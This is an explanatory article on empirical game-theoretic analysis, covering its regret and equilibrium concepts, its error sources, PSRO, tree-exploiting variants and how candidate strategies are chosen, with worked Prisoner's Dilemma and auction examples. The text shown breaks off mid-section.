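# Empirical game-theoretic analysis: studying multi-agent learning through one-shot games estimated by simulation

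## What empirical game-theoretic analysis is for, and the game theory it uses

Empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) is a way of studying strategic situations that a computer can simulate but that are too complex to write out and solve in full. The analyst picks a few strategies, simulates them playing against one another, records in a table how well each does against the others, and applies ordinary game theory to the table. Researchers have used EGTA since about 2000 to study auctions, supply chains, financial markets, negotiation, poker, Go and the video game StarCraft.

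Game theory normally starts from a complete description of a situation, including who takes part, what each participant can do and know at every point, and what every outcome is worth to each of them. A programmer can code a stock exchange's rules for matching orders, but a trader's options include every way of reacting to every possible run of prices. *Strategic Agent-Based Modeling of Financial Markets* (2017) argues that understanding algorithmic trading takes a level of detail that often rules out an analytic solution. StarCraft's rules are fully explicit in its software, but it has far too many strategies to list. The same difficulty arises in programs of a few lines, when software agents bargain or set prices against one another over many rounds. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) study automated sellers of this kind in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. Modellers have often simplified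 such cases until they could solve them. Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008), in *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games*, describe this as a compromise that loses fidelity. They describe empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) as the alternative, which keeps the detailed simulator and estimates a game from it.

### The terms

The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates nearly all the vocabulary. Two *players*, the participants whose choices affect the outcome, each choose an *action*, or single move, which is either to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Playing this ten times and adding up the scores makes a *multi-stage game*, in which players move more than once and can react to what they have seen. A *policy* is a rule that maps what a player has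 observed to its next action. For example, the policy tit for tat cooperates in round one and then copies the other player's previous action.

A *normal-form game* has no stages. Every player picks one option without seeing the others' picks, and a table lists what each player earns for each combination. Any multi-stage game becomes a normal-form game if each player picks a complete policy at the outset, but the table soon gets out of hand. Over the ten rounds of the dilemma a player could face any of 349,525 different histories, so it has $2^{349,525}$ deterministic policies, a number with more than 100,000 digits. EGTA lists only a few. With just tit for tat and a policy that always defects, the game shrinks to this, with the row player's total first:

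| | Tit for tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **Always defect** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Each label in the margins stands for a *meta-strategy*, which is a whole policy, or a learning rule with its starting point, treated as one option. A *pure strategy* is one definite option, such as always defecting. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over options, such as tossing a coin to choose between the two policies. A *profile* is one choice of strategy for every player.

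A *best response* is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. Against the coin-tosser, tit for tat earns 19.5 on average and always defecting earns 12, so tit for tat is the best response. Against a player who always defects, tit for tat earns 9 and always defecting earns 10, so always defecting is the best response. When every player's strategy is a best response to the others', the profile is a *Nash equilibrium*. The game in this table has two equilibria in pure strategies, one where both players choose tit for tat and one where both always defect. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player picks tit for tat with probability 1/17.

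Most profiles are not equilibria, and *regret* measures how far they miss. Write $\sigma$ for a profile, $\sigma_{-i}$ for the strategies in it of everyone except player $i$, $u_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff and $S_i$ for the list of pure strategies open to that player. Player $i$'s regret is

$$\text{regret}_i(\sigma) = \Big[\max_{s \in S_i} u_i(s, \sigma_{-i})\Big] - u_i(\sigma),$$

and the regret of the profile is the largest of the players' regrets. Suppose the row player uses tit for tat and the column player always defects. The row player could gain 1 by switching and the column player 16, so the profile's regret is 16. At a Nash equilibrium it is zero.

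The maximum in the formula is taken over only the listed options. Two tit-for-tat players have no regret in the small table. In the full ten-round game, one of them could copy the other for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, earning 32 instead of 30, so the profile has a regret of 2. Every Nash equilibrium of the full game has both players defecting in all ten rounds. The cooperative equilibrium exists only because the table leaves out the policies that would break it. Adding options can raise a profile's regret but never lower it, so regret computed over a short list is a lower bound on regret in the full game.

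A game is *symmetric* when all players have the same options and a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how many of the others make each choice. The Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetric. Suppose instead that two friends want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. This game is not symmetric, because the payoffs change if the friends swap places.

A programmer may write the policies in a table, or a program may learn them through *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods in which the program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to increase them. Deep reinforcement learning stores the policy in a neural network, which can handle far more situations than anyone could list individually.

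### The procedure

Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of the field, use an auction as their running example. Three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another. In each round the highest sealed bid wins, and the winner pays what it bid. A study goes like this:

1. Choose the strategies. One simple rule is to work out how much the next good would add to the value of the goods already won, and to bid a fixed fraction of that. The survey's list holds three fractions: 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.
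2. Simulate. Run the auction many times for every distinct combination of the listed rules, here 10,000 times each.
3. Estimate. Average what each rule earned in each combination and enter the averages in a payoff table.
4. Solve. Find the equilibria of the table.
5. Test. Look for a strategy outside the list that would earn more against the solution than the solution's own strategies do.
6. Extend. Add that strategy, simulate the new combinations and go back to step 4. Deciding what to add is a research problem of its own, which Wang, Ma and Wellman, in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, call strategy exploration.

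The survey's simulations give these average earnings for one bidder, by its own fraction and those of its two rivals:

| Own fraction | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.7 | 39.8 | 36.9 | 32.0 | 28.0 |
| 0.5 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 37.6 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 29.9 |
| 0.7 | 28.9 | 27.0 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 |

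Bidding 0.7 earns less than bidding 0.5 in every column. Once 0.7 is dropped, bidding 0.3 earns more than bidding 0.5 in every remaining column, so the only equilibrium has everyone bidding 0.3. For step 5, the survey also simulated a bidder at 0.4 against two rivals at 0.3. That bidder earned about 50.5, just short of the 51.5 from bidding 0.3, so the equilibrium passes that test. But earnings against two rivals at 0.3 rise steadily as the fraction falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and 0.3 is the lowest fraction on the list, so the natural next candidate would be 0.2.

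### Four objects and the gaps between them

Drawing a conclusion about bidders from that table involves four objects. The *real situation* is the auction, market or contest of interest. The *base game* is the full multi-stage game that the simulator defines, with every strategy it allows. The *restricted game* limits each player to the listed meta-strategies but has exact payoffs, which nobody observes directly. The analyst solves the *empirical game*, which is the restricted game with payoffs estimated from simulation.

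Modelling error is the difference between the real situation and the base game. In a five-bidder version of the auction, by the survey's estimates, each bidder gets 37.6 when all five use 0.3, but a bidder who alone moves up to 0.5 gets 39.2. The three-bidder equilibrium is therefore not an equilibrium with five bidders, and an analyst who miscounted the bidders would recommend the wrong bid however carefully the simulations were run. Wellman and Mayo (2024), in *Navigating in a space of game views*, treat any game model as one of many possible views of a situation and argue for reasoning across several. Modelling error nearly disappears for StarCraft, where the software is the situation being studied, but for a stock exchange it can come from anything the modeller assumed about the traders and their information.

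Restriction error is the gap between the base game and the restricted game that comes from leaving strategies off the list. It produced the false cooperation in the ten-round dilemma. *Approximation of Nash Equilibria in Bayesian Games* (Armantier, Florens and Richard, 2008) gives conditions under which the gap closes in games where players hold private information. It solves these games with each player confined to a constrained set of strategies, then lets the sets grow, each containing the last, until together they come arbitrarily close to every strategy in the full space. If that space is compact (roughly, bounded and without missing limit points) and expected payoffs vary continuously with the strategies, any sequence of constrained equilibria has a subsequence that converges to a Nash equilibrium of the full game. This supports using restricted sets in principle, but the result holds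 only in the limit and gives no bound on the error for a fixed number of strategies, such as three or thirty bidding rules.

The gap between the restricted game and the empirical game is sampling error. In the auction table, a bidder facing two rivals who bid 0.5 earns 36.9 by bidding 0.3 and 36.8 by bidding 0.5. Without that difference of 0.1, "everyone bids 0.5" would be a second equilibrium, in which each bidder would earn 36.8 instead of the 51.5 from the all-0.3 equilibrium. If the exact payoffs differed by 0.1 in the other direction, the restricted game would have an equilibrium that the empirical game lacks. Sampling error can also produce a *spurious equilibrium*, one that the empirical game has and the restricted game does not. More simulation runs shrink this gap but not the other two.

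### Where the method came from

Economists were the first to propose restricting players' strategy sets and computing solutions with simulation, in a 1998 working paper by Armantier, Florens and Richard titled *Empirical Game Theoretic Models*. In their survey, Wellman and colleagues credit the 2000 paper of the same title, by the same three economists, with the concept of an empirical game defined by a constrained strategy set. In computer science, the earliest published case Wellman and colleagues could find of a game model estimated by simulating written strategies is Walsh's Michigan doctoral thesis, *Market protocols for decentralized supply chain formation* (2001), in which agents bid in an auction that decided whether a supply chain formed and who took part.

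Walsh then joined a group at IBM that was simulating digital markets. Their 2002 paper studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies, treating whole bidding rules rather than single bids as the strategies. It was the first to argue explicitly for equilibrium analysis of games estimated this way. At the University of Michigan, Michael Wellman turned the approach into a long research programme and named it in *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2006). "Empirical" refers to the tools, which include simulation, sampling, search and machine learning, whereas most game theory at the time relied on deduction.

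Much of the Michigan work dealt with the Trading Agent Competition, a series of tournaments in which research groups entered trading programs they had written independently, providing a ready-made list of strategies. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* covers agents from the 2005 tournament and reports interactions among them that the tournament had not shown. It then adds the 2006 agents and compares them using the resulting equilibrium as a fixed population of opponents.

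In 2017, researchers at DeepMind combined EGTA with deep reinforcement learning in policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a loop that solves the empirical game, trains a new policy against the solution and adds that policy to the game. Interest in the method grew sharply afterwards. Most empirical games are still normal-form tables, although *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) uses a variant that represents the order of moves as a tree.

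### How it differs from agent-based modelling

Agent-based modelling, an older practice in the social sciences, also simulates many interacting agents. Its pioneers mostly avoided assuming strict rationality or equilibrium, and instead gave agents rules of thumb or let them adapt. Wellman and colleagues object that a modeller can then produce almost any outcome by choosing suitable behaviours. EGTA uses the same kind of simulator, but selects the behaviours that agents would keep if each were free to switch.

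The assumption about how agents behave can drive a simulation's result even when the environment stays the same. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) simulated farmers along the Amu Darya river in Central Asia over 100 years, using the same model of water, crops and fish in every version. In the conventional agent-based version, a farmer whose last harvest fell below subsistence irrigates one more field if savings allow. In other versions, a language model plays the farmer, or the farmers play an equilibrium of a game that an expert has refined. The versions produced strikingly different patterns of collective behaviour, though these differences do not by themselves favour equilibrium over rules of thumb. The study uses the name EGTA loosely, since in one version a language model both proposed the game and chose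 the farmers' moves.

The case for equilibrium is strongest where someone can and will replace a strategy that does badly, as a trading firm would replace its software. It is weaker for farmers with long habits and little information. For agents that learn while they play, it depends on whether their learning leads to an equilibrium, which can't be determined from the payoff table alone.

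## Reducing a multi-stage game to one choice among policies

An EGTA simulator may run a game of hundreds of moves, but the payoff table describes a game in which each player moves once. Each player picks a policy from a list before play starts and keeps it to the end. The simulator plays the game out, and the table records each player's expected total payoff. The IBM group that modelled digital markets in 2002 reduced its pricing and bidding games this way. Wellman and colleagues credit the group with the *heuristic payoff table*, a compact version for symmetric games that lists how many players use each strategy rather than which ones.

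A player loses nothing by choosing a policy in advance if the list of policies is complete, because a full policy covers every situation. It can contain an instruction such as "cooperate until round six, then defect if the other player has defected twice". Any loss comes from shortening the list, since the player can then do in mid-game only what some listed policy would have done there.

### Ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

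The reduction can change a game's incentives. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. When the players instead choose between tit for tat and always defecting for ten rounds, each does best by matching the other's choice, so the reduced game is a *coordination game*.

The cooperative equilibrium's regret of 2 came from a missing policy, tit for tat with a defection in round ten. Suppose the analyst adds it to the list:

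| | Tit for tat | Tit for tat, but defect in round ten | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30, 30 | 27, 32 | 9, 14 |
| **Tit for tat, but defect in round ten** | 32, 27 | 28, 28 | 9, 14 |
| **Always defect** | 14, 9 | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

The new policy earns 32 against tit for tat, so two tit-for-tat players are no longer in equilibrium. Two players using the new policy are in equilibrium, because each earns 28 and would earn 27 by switching to tit for tat or 14 by always defecting. Both players always defecting is also still an equilibrium.

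The analyst has removed the known flaw, but the new cooperative equilibrium has the same regret. If one player is certain to defect in round ten, the other can defect from round nine. That player then earns 3 in each of the first eight rounds, 5 in the ninth and 1 in the tenth, for a total of 30, which is 2 more than the equilibrium payoff of 28.

The argument repeats all the way down. Write "defect from round $k$" for a policy that plays tit for tat before round $k$ and defects from then on. Two players who both use it earn

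$$3(k-1) + (11-k) = 2k+8$$

each, while a player who starts defecting one round earlier against it earns

$$3(k-2) + 5 + (11-k) = 2k+10.$$

The difference is 2 for every $k$ from 2 to 10. If the analyst keeps adding the best response to the cooperative equilibrium, eight additions lower its payoff from 30 each to 14 each and leave its regret unchanged. After the ninth addition, defecting from round two, always defecting is the only equilibrium left in the table.

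The answer therefore depends on the stopping rule. An analyst who accepts a regret of 2 stops at the original two-policy table and reports that each player earns 30, while one who requires a smaller regret continues to the end and reports that each earns 10. If the solver had picked the always-defect equilibrium from the original table, the analyst would have found no profitable deviation and stopped immediately, with the right answer for the base game. Regret does not measure how far the players' behaviour or earnings are from those in an equilibrium of the base game.

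### What the reduction assumes

The analyst collects a list of strategies before the game-theoretic analysis begins. Any program that runs in the simulator can be on the list, even one whose workings nobody can describe. For example, *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) treated successive versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as the options in a table, with no need to analyse individual moves. However, as in the dilemma above, any equilibrium found this way is an equilibrium only relative to the strategies on the list.

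Game theorists call a player's private characteristics, such as how much a bidder values the goods in an auction, its *type*. The simplest tables also rely on the assumption that every player's type comes from the same probability distribution and that a player chooses its policy without regard to its type. Each cell then needs only one average payoff per strategy, instead of one for every combination of types.

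A policy may still use the bidder's type. The rule "bid 0.3 of the good's added value" produces a high bid from a bidder who wants the good badly. But the bidder cannot choose between *rules* according to its type. Suppose that, against some fixed set of rivals, rule A earns 10 for a bidder with high values and 2 for one with low values, rule B earns 6 and 4, and the two kinds of bidder are equally common. A has the higher payoff in the table, with an average of 6 against 5 for B, although a low-value bidder would do better with B. Adding a combined policy that uses A when values are high and B when they are low solves this problem and raises the average to 7.

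The assumption most open to dispute is that all players choose from a single shared list of policies. It allows a symmetric table, which reduces the number of combinations to simulate. The assumption is most plausible in an open market where trading rules circulate as published papers or commercial software, so any firm can copy a rule that does well. It is much less plausible where firms keep their software secret, or where one firm has the computing power to train policies that its rivals cannot.

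In the dilemma, for example, suppose the column player has all three policies from the table above and the row player has only tit for tat and always defecting. In the cooperative equilibrium, the row player now uses tit for tat, the column player defects in round ten, and they earn 27 and 32. If we had given both players the same three policies, we would have predicted 28 each, and with the same two policies, 30 each. Both predictions ignore the fact that matters most to the row player, which is that its opponent has a policy it lacks.

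In some games the players are not interchangeable. Tuyls and colleagues give the examples of buyers and sellers, defenders and strikers in robot football, and speakers and hearers in language. Analysts had often dealt with such cases by averaging over the roles. An alternative is to use what Wellman and colleagues call a *role-symmetric* game, in which players are interchangeable only within a role and each role has its own list of strategies, so buyers choose from one list and sellers from another.

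For two roles, Tuyls and colleagues split the game into two symmetric games, one made from each player's payoffs. In a version of the game where two friends choose between concerts, the first friend earns 3 if they hear Bach together and 2 if they hear Stravinsky together, the second friend's payoffs are the reverse, and both earn nothing apart. In the mixed equilibrium, the first friend picks Bach with probability 3/5 and the second with probability 2/5. If one population plays against itself using only the first friend's payoffs, it is in equilibrium when 2/5 of its members pick Bach, which is the *second* friend's probability. The second friend's payoffs likewise give 3/5, the first friend's probability. An analyst can therefore find equilibria of the two-role game from the two single-population games, provided that both players' mixtures give weight to the same set of options. Tuyls and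 colleagues applied the method to Leduc poker, a much-simplified form of poker, using policies that PSRO had generated.

### What the table leaves out

Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of PSRO, that the simulations involve a sequence of observations and decisions, which the normal-form game discards. The first thing lost is timing. For example, a reader can't tell from the cell with payoffs of 9 and 14 that the defector gained its whole lead in round one. If the game stopped after five rounds, the totals would be 4 and 9, but the analyst would have to simulate again to find them because they can't be worked out from the ten-round table.

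The table also doesn't record what each policy needs to observe. Tit for tat depends on the other player's last action, while always defecting does not. If the players could no longer observe one another, every tit-for-tat entry would be invalid.

The table also doesn't let players change policies partway through the game. A player who chose tit for tat and has seen its opponent defect four rounds in a row could use that information to switch policies in the base game. In the restricted game, it can do so only if the analyst has listed a policy that includes the switch.

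The subtlest loss is the difference between a credible threat and an empty one. Suppose a proposer offers a responder either an even split of 10 or a split of 8 to 2 in the proposer's favour. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The responder's policies are to accept either offer or to refuse the uneven one:

| | Accept either offer | Refuse 8 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Offer 5 to 5** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
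| **Offer 8 to 2** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

The table has two pure equilibria. In one, the proposer offers 8 to 2 and the responder accepts. In the other, the proposer offers an even split because the responder would refuse anything else. That refusal is an empty threat, since a responder who has been offered 2 gets nothing by refusing. Both profiles are still Nash equilibria of the normal form, which contains only policies chosen in advance and not the responder's decision after seeing the offer. In a game with any randomness, the estimates of the responder's two payoffs of 5 will differ slightly because they come from separate simulations, so whether the empty-threat equilibrium appears in the empirical game will depend on which estimate is higher.

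Credibility matters in applied work because economists have long explained price-fixing by the threat of a price war. Luo and colleagues looked for credible threats in pairs of pricing policies that had trained together, and found no evidence of any.

### Keeping part of the tree

An *extensive-form game* keeps the order of events by representing the game as a tree. Each node is a point where a player acts or a chance event occurs, and each branch is an action or a chance outcome. An *information set* groups the nodes that the player about to move cannot tell apart. Writing out the whole tree of a complex simulator is as infeasible as listing every policy, but an analyst can include a few of its branches and leave the rest inside the simulator.

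In *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2022) call this approach tree-exploiting EGTA. In their simplest example, player 1 picks one of ten actions, which affects the odds that a chance event comes out as A or B. Player 2 sees the event but not the action, and picks one of ten responses. The tree records whether A or B happened as well as the final payoffs, while a normal-form table would record only the payoffs.

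That extra record improves the payoff estimates themselves. Say ten runs of one pair of strategies earn player 1 an average of 95.9, the figure a normal-form table would hold. In the six runs where A occurred the average is 97.5, and in the four where B occurred it is 93.5. Ten more runs, with the same action by player 1 and a different strategy for player 2, produce A five times. The odds of A depend only on player 1's action, so all twenty runs bear on them, and the estimate is 11 in 20, or 0.55. The payoff estimate becomes

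$$0.55 \times 97.5 + 0.45 \times 93.5 = 95.7.$$

Konicki and colleagues prove that, for the same number of runs per profile, the error bound for the tree is $1/\sqrt{c}$ times the bound for the table, with high probability. Here $c$ is the number of listed profiles whose runs take the same first branch. With $c = 2$, as in the example, the bound shrinks by about 29 per cent. The estimate in the example improves by less, because only the odds of A use all twenty runs, while the averages of 97.5 and 93.5 still come from six runs and four.

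Experiments compared the tree version with the table version on three two-player games with randomly drawn chances or payoffs, the largest of which gives each player 3,652 information sets. The tree version had clearly lower payoff errors in all three, and recording even one chance event brought most of the visible improvement. In the full PSRO loop, with the same simulation budget, the tree version reached solutions whose average regret in the true game was at least as low as the table version's, usually in fewer rounds. The difference in computing time varied widely. In the middle game, the table version finished within 6 minutes, while the tree version took between 3 minutes and 5 hours, depending on the method used to solve the tree. In the largest game, the tree version took at most an hour and the table version took between 4 and 90 minutes.

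In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) make the tree usable with neural-network policies by labeling its branches with whole trained policies instead of single actions. At a decision point in the tree, a player picks a policy and follows it until reaching its next decision point in the tree, where it may pick a different one. This restores mid-game switching, but only at the decision points the analyst chose to include.

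If the analyst offered each new policy at every information set, the tree would grow to 3,000 or 4,000 information sets after five rounds of PSRO. Konicki and colleagues instead offer it at a fixed number, $M$, of information sets per player in each round. They choose these sets at random, favoring those where the new policy is expected to gain more. Their main test was a bargaining game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide five to seven items. Each player has private values and a private fallback offer, and may reveal whether that offer is high or low. Even with $M = 1$, the tree version beat normal-form PSRO, and values of 4 and 8 did better than 1 or 16. A larger $M$ covers more of the game early on, but it spreads the same simulation budget over more paths, so the estimate for each path is less accurate.

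With a tree, an analyst can also rule out empty threats. A *subgame* is a part of the tree that starts at a point the mover can identify exactly and contains everything that may follow. In a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, the players are in Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that equilibrium play never reaches. In the division of 10, the uneven offer starts a subgame in which the responder chooses between 2 and nothing. Refusing is not a best response there, so the equilibrium that relies on refusal is not subgame-perfect. Konicki and colleagues compute subgame-perfect equilibria by solving the smallest subgames first and holding those solutions fixed while they solve the larger ones.

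They then asked whether new policies should train against subgame-perfect opponents or ordinary Nash opponents. In the bargaining game, training against subgame-perfect opponents reduced regret faster at the two best settings of $M$, with p-values between 0.006 and 0.021 in three of the four comparisons. The advantage was less consistent at other settings. It appeared even when the researchers judged the final result by ordinary Nash equilibrium, so scoring the method on the property it targets doesn't fully explain it. They suggest that an equilibrium that relies on empty threats may be especially easy to exploit in the full game, which would make it a poor training target, but they did not test this intuition.

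Subgame perfection can fail to rule out an empty threat when a player does not know which of several histories has occurred, because no subgame begins at that player's decision. The solution concept in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) addresses this by adding beliefs. At each information set, the player assigns probabilities to the histories it cannot distinguish, and its strategy must be a best response given those probabilities. At information sets reached in equilibrium, the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. At the others, a further condition keeps the beliefs consistent with what is plausible given the strategies.

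To find such equilibria, the team modified counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which solves a game by playing it repeatedly and shifting probability towards actions that would have done better. The new version also updates the beliefs on every pass. Its proof of convergence covers only two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so the team tested it on other games, using roughly 2,000 empirical games derived from a variant of the card game Goofspiel. After 500 passes, the most a player could gain by changing its action at any one information set averaged about 0.01, in games with payoffs of around 10. Running times were usually longer than for ordinary CFR but of the same order of magnitude.

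The new equilibrium gave mixed results as a source of training opponents. In the bargaining game it did no better overall than ordinary Nash equilibrium. It mostly did better in another Goofspiel variant, where one player never sees the other's current move, but that comparison used five trials per setting, compared with twenty-five for bargaining. The team argues that beliefs help only where uncertainty persists. In the bargaining game, much of the uncertainty ends once the players reveal their signals, and most of the remaining information sets contain a single history.

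Keeping more of the tree does not always help. In the 2025 experiments on Goofspiel, trees that left out the chance events of the last one or two rounds tended to do better than the tree that kept all three. The three papers give good evidence that keeping a little of the tree structure helps in small two-player games. They give much less evidence about a game the size of StarCraft, where the analyst would have to guess in advance which few events to include as branches.

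### Three meanings of "meta-strategy"

Researchers use "meta-strategy" in three different senses, which are easy to confuse across papers. Tuyls and colleagues use it to mean an overall style of play, such as "aggressive", "tight" or "passive" in poker, that a player can choose in the one-shot game.

In the PSRO literature, "meta-strategy" usually means a probability distribution over a player's policies. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026), which applies PSRO to the search for problem-solving heuristics, defines it as a mixed strategy over a player's current list of policies. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PSRO, uses the word for both policies and mixtures. It describes EGTA as the study of meta-strategies obtained through simulation, meaning policies, but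 its *meta-strategy solver* outputs a mixture. A player who mixes three policies 50, 30 and 20 per cent has three meta-strategies if the word means policies and one if it means a mixture.

Luo and colleagues use "meta-strategy" for a family of strategies that pairs a category of starting policy with a rule for updating it during play. They sort pretrained policies by how well they cooperate with their training partners and how well they do against an opponent that exploits them. Tit for tat and "win-stay, lose-shift", a policy that repeats its last action after a good result and changes it after a bad one, both cooperate well in training. Tit for tat also does well against a best response, while win-stay, lose-shift can be exploited, so the two belong to different categories. A meta-strategy might be "start from a policy that cooperates but is exploitable, and learn quickly". To run it, the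 researchers draw one policy from the category and let it learn.

The clearest convention uses "meta-strategy" for the option, "mixture" for the distribution over options, and the inherited name "meta-strategy solver" for the rule that picks a mixture. A family of the kind Luo and colleagues define counts as a meta-strategy under this convention, because "draw a starting policy from this category and update it by this rule" is a complete instruction that a player can adopt before play begins. Its payoff is an average over the draws as well as over the randomness of the game, so one simulated match gives less information about it than about a fixed policy. Bighashdel and colleagues note that other researchers call the payoff table an empirical game or a meta-game, while they use "restricted game" whether the payoffs are exact or estimated.

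## Choosing the candidate strategies: written rules, trained policies and language models

Leaving one policy off the list made cooperation look stable in the ten-round dilemma. No analyst can list every policy, so the results depend heavily on where the listed ones come from, and each source tends to leave out different policies.

### Written rules

Published heuristics are the natural place to start when people have already worked on a game, because someone thought each rule worth using and anyone can read it. *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions* (Wellman, Sodomka and Greenwald, 2012) compared 44 bidding rules, many of them from the literature. Three to eight bidders bid on five or six goods in separate, simultaneous sealed-bid auctions. Bidding is hard in such auctions because a bidder who needs two time slots on a machine may win only one and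 have no use for it. The goods were complements of this kind in three of the five environments and interchangeable in the other two. Only seven of the 44 rules were played with positive probability in an equilibrium in any environment.

Many published rules need a price forecast before they can run, and a rule with a poor forecast may lose for that reason alone. The researchers therefore looked for forecasts that come true when every bidder acts on them. Their program starts by treating every price as equally likely. It then simulates auctions in which all bidders use the rule, moves the forecast towards the resulting prices, and repeats these two steps until the forecast and the prices nearly agree.

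One of the seven successful rules estimates a good's value to the bidder under each of 64 sampled sets of prices and bids the average. It did very well where goods complemented one another and poorly where they were interchangeable, so an analyst who tested it in only one kind of environment would have misjudged it.

If a rule has an adjustable number in it, the analyst can list several settings, like the three bidding fractions in the sequential auction. Because the settings have an order, the analyst can use the results to choose the next candidate, as with 0.2 in the auction. Results for unrelated rules rarely help in this way. But every setting shares the rule's limitations. A bidder who always bids the same fraction cannot bid a lower fraction on the first good to allow for the two still to come. Allowing a separate fraction for each good would fix that, but it would increase the number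 of strategies from three to 27 and the number of distinct strategy combinations for three bidders from ten to 3,654.

Wellman and colleagues note in their survey that a neural network is also a rule with adjustable numbers. It has far too many of them to search with a grid of values, so the analyst sets them by training.

### Trained policies, and the runs that produce them

Training can find strategies nobody thought of, and a single run can supply several, because a program can save copies of the network, called checkpoints, as it learns. Checkpoints take little computation to save and cover a range of skill, but neighbouring ones may play almost identically. A training method called fictitious co-play therefore keeps only a few. One implementation starts with 100 checkpoints from each of 32 runs and keeps three per run: the first, the last, and the one at which the players' joint reward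 was half its final level. Fictitious co-play uses these checkpoints as training partners, but the same selection method would also work for choosing the strategies in a payoff table.

That implementation comes from *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024), which mainly addresses the randomness of training, a problem that written rules do not have. A *seed*, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, affects the network's initial settings and the moves it tries during training. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce policies that behave quite differently, so the analyst must decide whether to treat the policy or the algorithm that produced it as the strategy.

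What counts as a strategy depends on who is choosing what. If a company has trained one network and will deploy it, the strategy is that network's policy. If the question is which training method to adopt, the strategy is the algorithm, and any one policy is only a sample of what it might produce. For agents that keep learning during play, like the pricing programs that Luo and colleagues study, the strategy also includes the updating rule.

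Agents can score much higher with partners from their own training run than with partners from another run. Suppose an algorithm trains two copies of an agent together on the game in which two friends choose between Bach and Stravinsky, and half the runs settle on Bach and half on Stravinsky. Agents from the same run always meet, and each averages 2.5 over the two roles. Agents from separate runs meet only half the time and average 1.25. A table built from a single run would therefore list 2.5 for the algorithm against itself, twice what two people would get on average if they trained their agents separately.

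Li and Wellman treat each algorithm as a mixed strategy that picks one of its possible policies at random. They tested 17 candidates on a negotiation game like the bargaining game that Konicki and colleagues used, but without the fallback offers. Fourteen were training methods and three were simple written rules. Their procedure has the following steps:

1. Run each candidate with ten seeds, which gives 170 policies.
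2. Play every policy against every other, 20,000 times per pairing. With 170 possible first movers and 170 second movers, that comes to 578 million games.
3. For each candidate, draw ten seeds at random from its ten, allowing repeats, and average the payoffs over the draws. The result is a table with 17 rows and 17 columns.
4. Solve the table and record whatever statistics are of interest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a million times, reusing the stored payoffs.

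*Bootstrapping* means resampling the existing data to see how much a result varies. Here it shows how much the conclusions depend on which training runs happened to be available.

The 20,000 games give a precise estimate of how one policy does against another, but only more training runs can show what policies other seeds would have produced. Li and Wellman scored each candidate by what a player would lose by using it while everyone else played an equilibrium of the table. Ten seeds were enough to rank the top four, which came out in the same order in both versions of the game. The best of them, R-NaD with a lookahead search added at playing time, lost 0.000 in the second version, with a 95 per cent interval of ±0.001, in a game where the whole pool is worth 10 to each player. The last policy trained by PSRO lost 0.906, ±0.213. Several candidates in the middle had overlapping intervals, so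 ten seeds did not settle their order.

Bootstrapping cannot reveal behaviour that none of the runs produced. If an algorithm settles on an unusual convention in one run out of twenty, ten runs will miss it 60 per cent of the time. Using few seeds also inflates the scores of algorithms whose agents do well with their own training partners. With ten seeds, ten of the hundred pairings in an algorithm's cell against itself match policies from the same run, which in the concert example would raise the expected entry from 1.25 to about 1.38. No fixed number of seeds is enough in general, because the number needed depends on how much an algorithm's runs differ and how close its rivals are in performance.

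The experiment also suggests an easy way to get new candidates from old ones, which is to add search at playing time. Every method to which Li and Wellman added search did better than the same network without it.

### Sorting trained policies by what they do

Training can produce hundreds of unlabelled networks. An analyst can sort them by behaviour and treat each class as a strategy. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) does this for two simple video games. The researchers wanted to study social dilemmas, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but individuals have a reason not to, without reducing cooperation to a single yes-or-no choice.

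In Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other after two hits. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward when both wolves are nearby. Each player learned separately, with its own neural network. In Gathering, players became more aggressive when apples were scarce and when removal lasted longer.

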